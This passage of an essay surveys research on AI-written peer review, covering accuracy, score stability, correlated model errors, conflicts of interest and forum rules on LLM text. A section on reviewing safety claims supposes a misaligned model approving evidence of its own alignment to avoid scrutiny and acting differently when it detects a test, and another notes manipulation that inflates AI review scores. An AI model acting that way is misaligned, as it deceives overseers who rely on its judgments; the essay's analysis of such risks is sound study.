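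Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice. For one review, it had only the manuscript and the human reviewers' instructions. For the other, it had instructions written for an AI and web search, which it used about twelve times per review. GPT-5.5 then compared AI and human reviews without knowing which was which, and former editors of major journals compared a sample of pairs. GPT-5.5 favoured the AI reviews in every area, and the editors favoured them too. Incorrect claims were about a third as common in the AI reviews as in the human ones, and the AI reviews had no fabricated sources.

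An AI judge's marks can be misleading, and it may favour AI prose. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, Qwen3-VL and Llama 4 Scout review 50 submissions to ICLR 2026, then had GPT-5 mark these reviews and the human ones out of 7. GPT-5 gave its own reviews an average of 6.7 and the human reviews 3.5. It gave Qwen3-VL's reviews 5.8, although the scores Qwen3-VL gave the papers had almost no relation to the human reviewers' scores. Llama 4 Scout's reviews did as well as the human ones, although they rarely pointed to a specific place in the paper and 47 of the 50 used phrases such as "highly recommend".

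To guard against this, King and Worthington used a judge from a different company than the reviewer, and rewrote human reviews in the AI's style to test whether style explained the preference. Before any comparison, they fixed which topics applied to each paper, so that the judge would not assess a review's comments on figures if the paper had none. They also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts, and tested whether Claude had benefited from training on work published after the paper. The former editors are probably the best safeguard, since a preference shared by LLMs cannot explain the editors' choices, though polish and thoroughness could still have swayed them.

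King and Worthington did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers, or what would happen if journals switched to AI reviewing at the same time. RapidPeer tells its reviewers to be comprehensive and not to dwell on whether the paper suits a particular journal. The study is therefore a good test of feedback to authors, and one that suits LLMs, but it provides less evidence about who should decide which papers to publish.

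Even so, GPT-5's reviews in Fichtl and colleagues' study referred to figures, tables, sections and equations far more often than the human reviews did, which makes it hard to assume that a machine-written review is not grounded in the paper. If a careful AI review can be better than the work of well-paid experts, it can certainly be better than a review written on the night of the deadline by someone who was required to review. Readers who dismiss criticism because an LLM wrote it will miss some of the best criticism available.

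### Covering the work

Fichtl and colleagues also measured how many of the weaknesses raised by human reviewers each AI review mentioned. GPT-5's reviews of the ICLR papers covered 52% of them, while one human reviewer typically covered 27% of the weaknesses that the others raised. But GPT-5's reviews were about 3,450 words long and made a median of 36 separate points, compared with 450 words and 11 points for the human reviews. When the researchers compared equal numbers of criticisms, GPT-5 did about as well as a human reviewer.

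GPT-5 covered 46% of the human reviewers' concerns classed as essential and only 12% of the minor ones, so the extra points were not just padding. A long review can be useful to an author, but someone has to check every point that no human reviewer raised.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues found a similar overlap between AI and human reviews in the natural sciences. An AI reviewer raised 27% of the points that a given human reviewer had made, and a second human raised 26%. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms resembled nothing in the human reviews, though different models often made the same points. At AAAI-26, 49% of reviewers and committee members agreed that the AI review had overlooked something a person would probably have caught, and 47% agreed that it had found something a person would have struggled to catch.

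Two journal comparisons from 2026 seem to disagree about how accurate and useful AI-written reviews are. In one, Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok compared ChatGPT's reviews of 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open* with human reviews. According to King and Worthington's summary, the human reviewers made more detailed and varied substantive points. Rajakumar and colleagues concluded that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgement and awareness of context.

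Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a peer reviewer*, had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini review 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal in "deep research" mode. They did not state which versions they used. Two investigators rewrote all 118 reviews, 41 by AI and 77 by people, into one format to hide their origin. Two editors then marked each review from 0 to 2 on seven criteria, including focus, balance, precision and politeness. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 out of 14 and the human ones 11.4. Zancanaro and colleagues count five criteria on which the AI reviews were clearly ahead, but the difference on a sixth, comprehension of the manuscript, also met their threshold for statistical significance.

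Both results could be right. The *BMJ Open* comparison looked at the points reviewers raised, while the cardiology editors rated the quality of each review on a very coarse scale. A review can be focused, balanced and polite and still raise few points. The AI reviews also scored so close to full marks that the scale could hardly distinguish a good review from an excellent one. The name "ChatGPT" also covers models of very different ability, so a weak result for one version is little evidence about another.

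### Judging importance and novelty

AI reviews do worst at telling a major contribution from a minor one. In 320 usable written comments from respondents on the AAAI-26 pilot, the most frequent complaint was weak judgement of novelty, significance and impact, and overemphasis on minor issues also came up often. One author, who otherwise praised the review, wrote that it leaned toward "exhaustive checklists". James Zou, who helped run the ICLR feedback trial, has reached a similar conclusion. Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) summarises his view as AI is good at spotting gaps, but people are still needed for judgement calls.

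Most LLMs tested score papers higher than human reviewers do, although models differ a good deal. In Fichtl and colleagues' sample of ICLR papers, the average score was 4.3 from human reviewers, 6.8 from GPT-5, and 7.9 from Llama and Qwen. GPT-5 ranked the papers somewhat as people did, with a correlation of 0.62, whereas Llama scored rejected papers as high as accepted ones. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS and found that most were too generous, especially to weaker papers. But GPT-5.4 scored ICLR papers about half a point lower than people did. The models also devoted less of their criticism to clarity than people did, and several devoted more to reproducibility.

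In medicine, the recommendations vary even more. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers*, a study of 300 ophthalmology manuscripts, reports that human reviewers recommended rejecting 73%, while ChatGPT and Gemini each recommended rejecting 2%. In the cardiology study, 41% of the AI reviews recommended rejection. The models in that study were prompted to apply the standards of a high-impact journal, which may have made them stricter.

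Zancanaro and colleagues then compared recommendations with the journal editors' final decisions. The AI reviews agreed with the decision on 67.5% of manuscripts, and the majority view of the human reviewers agreed on 71.9%. Zancanaro and colleagues call the AI "non-inferior", but 40 manuscripts are too few to show that. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 26 percentage points worse than the human reviewers to 17 points better. Half the manuscripts had been accepted, so random guessing would have matched about 50% of the decisions.

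An editor's decision is also a doubtful measure of a paper's worth. In *AI as a peer reviewer*, a letter replying to the study, Matsubara (2026) points out that acceptance also depends on timing, policy and how well a manuscript suits the journal. A lower-ranked journal rejected one of Matsubara's papers, then a higher-ranked one accepted it after only minor formatting changes. All 40 cardiology manuscripts, including the 20 that the journal rejected, have since been published. Kim, Yoon and colleagues recount that NeurIPS twice had two committees judge the same submissions, and that each time one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A reviewer who judged importance perfectly would therefore often disagree with the official decision.

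### Whether the score would be the same tomorrow

If a model scores the same paper differently each time it is run, the paper's acceptance can depend on which run is used. According to the news report *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026), Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland tested this in October 2026. They generated nearly 14,000 AI reviews of 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026, reviewing each paper ten times under identical conditions. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave 56.5% of the papers the same score all ten times. (The headline mistakenly presents this figure as the share whose scores drifted.) GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna did so for just over 30%.

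Voss treats this as a failure at the most basic task of reviewing, which seems too harsh, because ten identical scores in a row is a demanding test. If each run has the same chance *q* of giving a paper its usual score, all ten agree with probability *q*<sup>10</sup>, so a result of 56.5% needs a *q* of only about 94.5%. In practice *q* will vary between papers, with borderline ones changing score more often, but the calculation shows how quickly small fluctuations add up. For between 91.5% and 100% of papers, depending on the model, all ten scores stayed within one point of each other. One point can still decide a borderline case, so a conference that used such scores would do better to average several runs.

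Consistent scores are also not necessarily accurate. Llama 4 Scout gave nearly every ICLR paper in Fichtl and colleagues' sample an 8, which is consistent but of no use to an area chair. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on open research problems, tested two newer models as judges of the agents' work by having each grade every submission four times. GPT-6-Astra gave 86.5% of submissions the same overall grade every time, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. Yet Opus was slightly more consistent on the individual points of the marking scheme, at 93% to 95%. A submission had to pass every point to pass overall, so one changed answer could reverse the verdict. An editor may therefore be able to rely on an AI reviewer's individual findings even when its overall verdict is unstable.

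### Does this hold for conceptual alignment work?

None of these studies tested reviews of conceptual alignment papers, but some of the material they used was fairly similar. King and Worthington included formal models and purely qualitative research, and a third of the papers in the AAAI planted-error benchmark were about game theory and economics. Much of the mathematical work on alignment resembles the formal papers in those collections, so an AI reviewer should be well worth using to check a proof, search for a counterexample or rerun an experiment. For Dunbar and Aaronson's paper on random neural networks, this would include checking the theorem but not assessing the proposed research objective.

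There is much less evidence on how well AI reviewers judge whether an objective or a concept is the right one. Someone who plants an error in a sound paper knows what the reviewer should find. But the worst fault in a conceptual paper may be an unstated premise, such as an assumption about how a future system will pursue its goals. A small edit cannot create such a fault, and specialists may not agree that it is one. King and Worthington were able to ask former journal editors to judge their reviews, but a similar study of conceptual alignment work would have to draw on the field's few suitable reviewers.

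Judging novelty is a more practical difficulty. The AAAI-26 system had GPT-5 compare each paper with published work at leading venues and disregard preprints. In alignment, that instruction would exclude most of the forum posts where researchers have already made, answered or abandoned an argument. Organisers could easily change the instruction, but a model would still have to identify which of several thousand posts people in the field take seriously. Unfamiliarity with a subfield's conventions was already one of the main causes of error in AI reviews of natural science papers.

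Li and colleagues provide the only direct figures on safety papers. At ICLR 2025, the gap between LLM and human scores was smaller, or depended more on the model, in the AI safety and fairness track than in areas such as causal reasoning. This result is mildly encouraging, but the track probably contained little conceptual alignment work, and similar scores do not show that the criticisms were good.

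Newer models have also overtaken most of those in these studies. The AAAI-26 pilot used GPT-5, released in August 2025, so its finding that the AI judged significance poorly may already be out of date. Researchers could test newer models on alignment research by collecting forum posts whose authors later conceded a serious objection, giving an AI reviewer only the original post, and counting how often it raises the same objection. The posts would need to be more recent than the model's training data, which might otherwise include the objection.

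Until someone runs such a test, a reader can give some parts of an AI review more weight than others. An alleged gap in a proof is worth checking, whether a person or an AI found it. An AI reviewer's unsupported claim that an idea is unimportant or unoriginal deserves little weight, but if the review names an earlier post that made the same argument, the reader can compare the two.

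## What agreement shows when reviewers rely on the same models

An editor who is unsure about one review will usually ask for another and feel more confident if the two agree. The economist Joshua Gans, in *what to do about ai referee reports*, describes receiving five reports on a single paper. He suspected that an LLM had written the most positive one, and the detector Pangram flagged it as AI-written. Pangram also flagged a second report as entirely AI-generated and a third as AI-generated apart from its opening description of the paper. If those three came from similar models with similar blind spots, the editor had fewer than five separate opinions and no easy way to notice.

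### Why the errors have to differ

Two reviewers are independent if one's errors in judging a paper don't help us predict the other's. They may still agree, since two careful people working apart will both reject a paper with a broken proof. Their agreement is good evidence because they are unlikely to have made the same mistake. If both relied on the same faulty summary, they would also agree, but the second review would add almost no evidence.

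A standard formula puts a number on this. Suppose each of *n* reviewers gives a score equal to the paper's true merit plus an error. The errors average zero, all have the same variance σ², and any two of them have correlation *r*. The average of the scores then has an error variance of σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*. With *m* fully independent reviewers it would be σ² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reviewers:

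*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If four people's errors have a correlation *r* of 0.2, they count as 4 / 1.6 = 2.5 independent reviewers. Nine similar models with a correlation of 0.6 count as 9 / 5.8, or about 1.6. These values of *r* are illustrative. As the number of reviewers grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, so no number of models at 0.6 would count as more than 1.67.

The formula counts reviewers of one kind but does not account for how good each one is. Nine models could still beat four people if a single model's error variance were below about 62% of a single person's. The formula also leaves out any bias that affects every paper equally. If all nine models score every paper two points too high, their average will also be two points too high, although the ranking of the papers will be unaffected.

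### How much error reviewers share

Human reviewers agree only weakly. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) covers 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027, each with three public reviews, and reports a correlation of only 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the mean of the other two. This correlation differs from *r* because ratings reflect a paper's merit as well as the reviewer's error. But a figure this low suggests that people make large errors and mostly don't share them, so averaging more people should help. In a comparison on 99 papers, the percentiles Claude Opus 5.5 assigned to the papers (not its ratings) had a correlation of 0.44 with the mean rating of two human reviewers, compared with 0.23 for a third human. One model can therefore predict other reviewers' opinions better than a person can, but this comparison doesn't show how much a second model would add.

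Wei, Mueller and colleagues (*Second Opinions or Echoes?*, 2026) tested this on 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences from 2021 to 2025. They used eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. Each model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as another human's did. But all eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. If people's errors were uncorrelated, the formula would put *r* for these models at roughly 0.24 to 0.33, and any correlation among people's errors would raise that estimate. So 0.6 may be too pessimistic for models from different developers, though several copies of one model might well reach it.

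The pooled AI reviews also missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, such as using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None of them both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores. However, the study counts any departure from human ratings as an error, so if all eight models noticed a merit that people had overlooked, this would count as eight correlated errors.

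Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found a similar pattern at ICLR 2026. AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. Baumann and colleagues also examined 8,015 papers with at least one human and one AI-generated review. When they compared an accepted paper with a rejected one, the average human score was higher for the accepted paper about 82% of the time, and the average AI score 71%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI reviews because they made up only 21% of reviews at the conference, so most papers had fewer of them to average.

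Other results suggest that models differ more than this. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated the same 150 papers, and the rank correlations between their ratings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. Four of the six rated at least 80% of the papers "weak accept" or higher, while the other two rated only 7% to 17% that highly. The low correlations show that AI reviewers are not interchangeable, though reviewers that differ this much in strictness can still overlook the same flaw.

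Models may also fail together because some questions are hard. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, analysed 27,842 test items and found a median agreement between models of 0.498 after correcting for chance. After a further adjustment for the difficulty of each item, the median correlation was −0.018. This is a good reason not to attribute every shared failure to a shared defect. Editors still have a problem, though, because the whole panel can still misjudge a hard paper, and hard papers are the ones on which editors most need a second opinion.

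Adding a single AI reviewer reduces diversity only slightly. AI reviewers repeat one another's criticisms far more than people do, but Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that an AI's criticism matched a person's in 5.1% of pairs, compared with 3.4% for two people. An editor with three human reviews may therefore gain a good deal from one AI review, but much less from a second or third.

### Nine adjudicators and a rejected paper

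Wei and colleagues also had nine AI systems act as area chairs, deciding on papers after reading the reviews. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (December 2026) reported that all nine recommended accepting one paper that the conference had rejected when they read AI-written reviews of it. When they read the original human reviews instead, a majority recommended rejection.

The study cannot show whether the adjudicators or the conference made the right decision, so it cannot establish that the AI reviews misled the adjudicators. It compares AI decisions with human ones and has no separate measure of a paper's merit. Conferences make many doubtful decisions, as the NeurIPS experiments with two committees demonstrated. The adjudicators' change of mind does not support the conference's decision either, because the conference had based that decision on those same human reviews. Specialists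 who had seen neither set of reviews would need to reassess the paper to settle which decision was right.

The case does show that the adjudicators' unanimity was weak evidence. Most of the nine changed their verdict on the same paper when the reviews changed, so their votes depended heavily on the one set of reviews they shared. According to Newsroom America, all nine disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read human ones. If each adjudicator independently disagreed with the conference on 40% of papers, all nine would do so on only about one paper in 3,800.

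We would expect good adjudicators to disagree unanimously with a conference sometimes, since conferences sometimes make obvious mistakes. That could explain part of both figures. The gap of 5.4 percentage points between them comes from the reviews, and it may include both papers that the AI reviewers judged better than the conference did and papers that they judged worse.

### When the author used a model too

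Reviewers may also share a model with the author. If an LLM helped write a paper and an LLM then helps review it, the reviewer might approve of arguments and phrasing because they resemble the model's own. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) looked for this effect in more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. It used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text an LLM had produced, and classed texts above 15% as LLM-assisted.

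At ICLR 2024 and 2025, which score papers from 1 to 10, LLM-assisted reviews scored LLM-assisted papers 0.63 points higher than human reviews did, and other papers 0.25 points higher. The gap between these two figures was still 0.376 points after the researchers controlled for subject area. Because the papers might also have differed in quality, the researchers then compared scores within each of 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review. The gap fell to 0.096 points (*p* = 0.058), and among accepted papers they found no significant effect.

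Sharma and colleagues conclude that LLM-assisted reviews are lenient towards weak papers in general, and that LLM-assisted papers are more common among the weak ones. This explains most of the apparent favouritism towards LLM-assisted papers. The within-paper comparison by quality included only 333 LLM-assisted papers, so it could have missed a small preference. The method also can't show whether an author and a reviewer used the same model, which is when a preference seems most likely.

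The study also tested whole reviews written by GPT-4o, an older model, without human involvement. The model gave nearly every ICLR paper a 6 or 7, regardless of quality. Several such reviewers would agree almost perfectly, but their scores would give an area chair almost no information about a paper's quality.

Area chairs, who combine the reviews, also use LLMs. Up to 49% of the written recommendations at ICLR 2025 showed substantial signs of LLM text, so area chairs may be relying on the same model as the reviewers. Still, the chairs do not seem to have simply adopted the model's decisions. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to decide on 230 papers based on the human reviews, it accepted 19%, while the conference had accepted 46.5%.

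LLMs may also narrow what reviewers pay attention to. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, sorted the sentences of 188,198 ICLR and NeurIPS reviews by topic. After LLMs became widely available, reviews grew longer and more fluent, and gave more space to summary and clarity and less to originality and replicability. ICLR's submissions grew more than twentyfold between 2017 and 2025, so changes in who was reviewing could explain some of this. But the same differences were larger between LLM-assisted and other reviews, which makes LLMs a likely cause.

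This seems to conflict with the tests by Li, Xiong and colleagues, in which models criticised clarity less than people did and several commented more on reproducibility. But those tests covered criticisms in reviews that models wrote alone, whereas Wu and colleagues counted every mention of a topic, including praise, in reviews that people submitted. A person who uses an LLM to expand a few notes may well end up with more summary than the model would write if asked for a full critique. If three reviewers of the same paper all do this, possibly none of them will examine whether its idea is new.

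### Reading the AI's report first

A reviewer who reads an AI report before the paper can lose independence even without copying any of it, because they start with a list of problems to look for and a rough idea of the verdict. They may spend their time checking that list and never ask the questions they would have thought of on their own. If the report calls a weak experiment convincing, they may not examine the experiment closely.

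Relying on the same model mainly harms the panel as a whole, as a hypothetical example shows. Four people and an AI each judge a paper, with independent errors of equal variance. In one arrangement, the people read the AI's report first, and each gives a score halfway between the AI's and the one they would have given alone.

| Arrangement | Error variance of the average score | Equivalent number of independent reviewers |
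|---|---|---|
| Four people, no AI | 0.25 | 4 |
| Four people who read the AI's report first | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| Four people who write first, with the AI's score as a fifth | 0.20 | 5 |

Reading the report first makes each reviewer's score more accurate, cutting its error variance from 1 to 0.5. But all four scores now contain the same AI error, which averaging cannot remove, so the panel does worse than it would without the AI. A reviewer may rightly feel that the AI helped, even though the editor ends up with less information. This result depends on the numbers chosen. With only two reviewers, reading the report first would still be better than having no AI, though worse than adding the AI's score separately.

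People influence one another in the same way. Research cited by Sharma and colleagues found that most conference reviewers don't change their scores after seeing other reviews, but those who do tend to move towards consensus. Agreement reached this way is weaker evidence than the same agreement between reviewers who had not seen one another's scores.

Manipulation can also raise AI reviewers' scores without any improvement in the science. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a separate group at Oxford, report that these inflated reviews could then move editors' recommendations from rejection towards acceptance.

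If reviewers submit their own report before seeing the AI's, their first version can't contain errors picked up from it. They can then check the AI's points and add a correction, and an editor who keeps both versions can see what changed. The ICLR feedback trial in 2025 also had reviewers write first, although its AI commented on their reviews instead of giving its own verdict on the paper.

This order works only if reviewers do not consult an LLM privately beforehand. In *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, Gans (2026) also warns that reviewers who know what a later AI report will check may leave those checks to it. That could be a sensible division of labour if the AI does them well, but otherwise nobody will have done them properly. Gans also considers giving the report to only one of two reviewers, so that the editor gets one assisted and one unassisted opinion. A journal could test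 these policies without knowing any paper's true quality, by randomly varying who receives the report and comparing how much the reviewers disagree.

Some loss of independence may be worth accepting. UC Davis' *Fighting Fire with Fire* argues that even an AI less accurate than a human reviewer can improve the system if it takes over routine checks and leaves people more time for deeper evaluation. That is especially appealing in alignment, which has few qualified reviewers. An AI can check proofs and references without judging whether the paper is important, and the reviewer can make that judgment before seeing the results.

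### Reviewing safety claims about the model itself

AI safety papers often make claims about particular models, for example that a model does not deceive its users or that a company's monitoring would catch it if it did. A reviewer might then ask an LLM to assess a claim about that same LLM, its successor or the company that made it. The argument that this creates a conflict of interest runs as follows:

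1. The review could affect how people treat the model, its successor or its maker.
2. The model's training or aims may make it more likely to reach a favourable verdict.
3. Readers cannot measure that tendency well enough to correct for it.
4. A favourable verdict therefore deserves less weight than it would from an equally able reviewer with no such connection.

The first premise is true of any review that influences whether a company releases a model or whether outsiders trust its safety work.

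The second premise could be true even if the model has no motives. A company that profits from a reputation for safety also trains the model, and could unintentionally make it too favourable to the company's methods. Sharma and colleagues cite some related evidence from studies in which LLMs preferred their own text. But preferring one's own prose is different from being lenient about a safety claim, and their own study found little favouritism in actual peer review. So the premise is plausible, but this evidence does not establish it.

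Relying on the same model is more worrying if the model has aims of its own. Suppose a paper claims that a model is aligned, and a reviewer asks that model whether the evidence is convincing. An aligned model might approve because the evidence is good, and a misaligned one might approve to avoid scrutiny. If both would approve equally often, the approval is not evidence for or against alignment. The review would be least reliable when the paper's claim was false.

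Researchers could weaken the third premise by testing a model for bias. They could give it several versions of a safety paper that differ only in the company and model named, and compare its verdicts. This would reveal simple favouritism towards a name. However, the model might behave differently if it detected the test, and it might identify its own maker's methods even with the names removed.

Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion applies more to verdicts than to anchored criticism, which a reader can check whatever its source. If a company's own model finds nothing wrong with the company's safety report, the reader cannot infer from this that the report is sound.

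An editor can easily ask reviewers to use a model from another developer, which removes the most direct conflict of interest. But that developer may have its own interest in making a competitor look unsafe or AI in general look safe, and its model may make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one dataset, when two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different providers. Zinner likewise found that models' patterns of failure had little to do with which company made them.

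Human reviewers have conflicts of interest too, and an editor would normally avoid asking a company's employees to judge its safety claims. But three university researchers with no ties to the company might each consult its model privately. The editor would find this out only by asking each reviewer which model they had used and whether they had reached their own verdict first.

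## Whether it matters who wrote a comment, if the comment is sound

An editor has a good reason to ask which model a reviewer used, since two reviews from the same model add less than two independent ones. The reason to ask about a single sound comment is less obvious, because the flaw it identifies is there even if the poster copied the comment from Claude. Two forums where people discuss alignment work have still made rules about who wrote a text. The best reasons for such rules concern the parts of a comment that readers cannot check.

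### The argument from testimony

The essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), by the LessWrong writer TsviBT, starts from the same puzzle. Suppose two people think in quite different ways but publish identical texts. Readers only ever see the text, so it seems that the thinking behind it could make no difference to them. TsviBT argues that it does:

1. Readers want more than the words. They want to engage with the thinking of the person who produced them.
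2. As of 2025, LLM text has no such thinking behind it.
3. LLM text therefore cannot do the job in communication that a person's text does.
4. So people should not share LLM text as if someone had written it, and readers would be unwise to read it that way.

Readers care about the thinking partly because they have to trust one another about so much. A commenter who writes "I tried this on a larger model and it failed" may be the only person who knows whether that is true. Readers can still use the statement sensibly, because the commenter stakes some reputation on it and readers can remember who has been right before. They can also ask how confident the commenter is, or which other explanations the commenter considered and rejected. TsviBT would even welcome a literally false statement from someone struggling to express a real insight, because a reader may be able to work out what the person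 meant.

Readers also need to know where a claim came from. In TsviBT's example, David thinks that Alice should be ostracised because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, but Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve, so David has only one witness when he thinks he has two. Similarly, an author who gets the same objection from three forum users, each of whom pasted it from the same chatbot, has only one source for it.

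The claim that LLM text has no thinking behind it is much easier to dispute. TsviBT says that no mind is investigating, correcting itself or running experiments. Commenters replied that GPT-5 clearly does some of this when it writes code, finds a mistake and tries again. TsviBT answered that the investigation that matters is the kind that produces new concepts. One critic agreed that LLMs rarely do that unprompted, but thought it wrong to say flatly that they do not investigate. The critic seems to be right, and a claim about the models of 2025 was always likely to weaken as models improved.

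The rule can stand without the claim that LLMs lack the relevant mental states. LessWrong's March 2026 announcement of a new policy on LLM writing quoted TsviBT's argument and added that nobody needs to be confident of that claim, because it is enough that someone other than the poster produced the text. People usually condemn plagiarism for stealing credit, but it also misinforms readers about what the poster believes. If a reader asks why the poster is so sure of a claim, the poster may have to admit that they didn't write the sentence and, on rereading it, aren't sure at all. TsviBT agrees that LLM text would not be the poster's testimony even if LLMs had minds.

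This version of the argument is stronger, and it applies equally to human ghostwriters. One commenter on the essay observed that ghostwriting was never much of a problem on forums because ghostwriters cost far more than LLM tokens. The revised argument also supports a narrower rule that covers only unlabelled text, so it gives readers no reason to dismiss an objection whose poster openly credits an LLM. It also depends on what readers expect. If everyone assumed that an LLM had drafted most comments, an unlabelled one would mislead fewer people, though readers would also learn less from it about what the poster thinks.

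### Vouching that a comment is worth reading

Raemon, a LessWrong moderator who partly disagreed with the March policy, thinks false statements about the poster's own views are a smaller problem than statements nobody has judged worth reading, which an LLM can produce in any number. In Raemon's view, posting a statement implies that it is interesting and worth adding to the conversation, even if it isn't the poster's own opinion.

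This fits research criticism better than TsviBT's version does, because most criticism is about the paper and contains little about the critic. "The probe may be tracking superficial correlates of deception" contains no personal experience for an LLM to invent, and it may well be true. But anyone who posts it implies that the authors should spend time on it. Before LLMs, the effort of writing a comment was some evidence that its writer believed it deserved the authors' time. Another LessWrong user called writing something yourself a "proof-of-work", which LLMs greatly reduce.

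However, people can vouch for text they did not write, as editors do when they publish an article. So Raemon's argument counts only against posting LLM text without first judging it carefully. *LLM acceptable use policy*, on the writer Gwern's website, takes a similar position. Anyone can get a chatbot's reply to a comment, so posting that reply contributes nothing unless the poster has improved it. Gwern considers it spam without such improvements, which could include checking its facts or comparing several models' answers.

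TsviBT doubts that much LLM text is worth posting. If the text contains something surprising, either the poster hasn't investigated it and doesn't know whether it is right, or they have and could write something better themselves. If it contains nothing surprising, there is little reason to post it. This is persuasive about most pasted comments, but someone who has confirmed an LLM's counterexample may have nothing to add to it, and some people who know their subject well write poorly in English or slowly in any language. TsviBT accepts that the objection weakens the more a poster changes the text.

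### Standing by words someone else drafted

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda questioned LessWrong's new policy on LLM output in a comment under its announcement. He often dictates a rough draft, has Gemini turn it into prose using samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result. By his reading, the policy would have required him to label several of his popular posts as LLM output, which he expected readers to take as a sign of low quality. He suggested asking instead whether an author stands by a piece as much as if they had written it themselves.

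One moderator replied that this was roughly the standard they had in mind, but that people are surprisingly bad at judging whether they meet it. New users misjudge this most often, and high-karma users (those with many upvotes) still do so too often. LLM editing adds qualifiers and swaps words in ways that change the meaning, and authors miss the changes because they skim typical LLM prose. The moderators said that Nanda's posts were fine and offered to check other heavily edited posts before publication.

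They gave no figures for how often authors misjudge their own text, so this is only the impression of people who read many submissions. One exchange in the same discussion supports it. A user who dictated posts and had Claude tidy the transcripts was two-thirds of the way through a long series and said the results seemed no worse than their normal writing. The user later reread the posts, found them "basically useless" and replaced nearly every sentence. They mostly blamed their own dictation, which had made sense only to someone who already understood the subject. The user had misjudged whether the posts were good enough, which is close to Raemon's worry, but had not found that Claude had made them say something they didn't believe.

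### Judging an argument without its author

A commenter on *LLM-generated text is not testimony* compared two imaginary posts. One gives a 2,000-digit number that anyone can verify as a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, an unproved claim about a simple arithmetic procedure. The other is a collection of Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses. If an LLM turned out to have written both, the number would be as valuable as before, but the accounts would be worthless.

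Many comments on research mix claims that readers can check with claims that rest on the commenter's experience. A reader can check "Your test set shares its templates with your training set" by opening the files. "In my experience, probes like this stop working after further training" depends more on who wrote it. If an LLM made up the second sentence, the reader has lost some evidence, but the first is unaffected. Authorship can also help a reader decide whether to check a claim, especially if checking would take days, but it hardly matters once someone has confirmed the claim.

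Asking first who wrote a comment can also distract from its argument. Saunders (2026), in *No One Has Run the AI Studies*, gives the example of Zvezdelina Stankova, who teaches mathematics at Berkeley. She published an opinion piece urging the University of California to bring back the SAT admissions test, and had used AI to edit it, as the publication allowed. A student newspaper ran the piece through a detector and printed the score, 33%. By the end of the week she was defending herself in the press and, according to Saunders, nobody was discussing what she had said about admissions. This is one case, but researchers would have an obvious motive to respond to a damaging objection to their paper by asking who wrote it.

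A rule about wording also misses people who pass on an AI's mistakes in their own words. One EA Forum user argued that this is worse than checking the reasoning carefully and letting an AI draft the text. LessWrong's policy allows people to write up facts and arguments that an LLM found for them. Some commenters thought this was the larger danger, and pointed to a post on solar storms whose author had used LLMs in the research. LessWrong had curated the post, or selected it for wider attention. Another user later showed it to an expert and reported that its plasma physics was "mostly wrong". A defender of the curation came to think the post had more errors than it should have, but still thought its main thesis was fine and the criticism of LLM research was misdirected.

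Others in the discussion compared such errors to those of someone who relies on a bad website. The comparison seems fair, although people who overestimate LLMs may make more of these errors, and with more confidence. A rule about who wrote the words does little to prevent false claims, but it does give readers someone who chose the words and can explain where a claim came from.

### Work that an AI did most of

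In an exchange on *Raemon's Shortform*, a LessWrong page for short posts and discussion, Ebenezer Dukakis also objected that labelling AI-written text could drive away useful automated alignment research. Someone might spend weeks guiding an LLM to a good result, then see the write-up grouped with careless chatbot essays. They would also have to persuade people to read something marked as AI-written, and people who are good at research may not be good at persuasion.

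A moderator replied that LessWrong doesn't limit the use of LLMs for research, but that allowing unmarked LLM text would let in a lot of the bad material the site already rejects. The moderator also doubted that the models of early 2026 could do alignment research without an expert. An expert could verify a good result, then write it up or use their reputation to get people to read it.

The doubt about what models can do may already be out of date and would be a poor basis for a lasting rule. The suggestion about experts should hold up better, because however capable the model is, readers will want somebody competent to have checked a surprising result. But it favours people who already know an expert, and many newcomers to alignment do not.

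Another LessWrong user proposed giving LLMs their own accounts, so that each model could gain or lose karma for what it posted. Readers could then learn how often each model's objections turned out to be right, which would supply some of the track record that TsviBT thinks is missing. The record would be harder to interpret than a person's, because a model's comments depend heavily on the prompt and on which answers somebody chose to post, and because companies replace their models every few months.

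### Three cases

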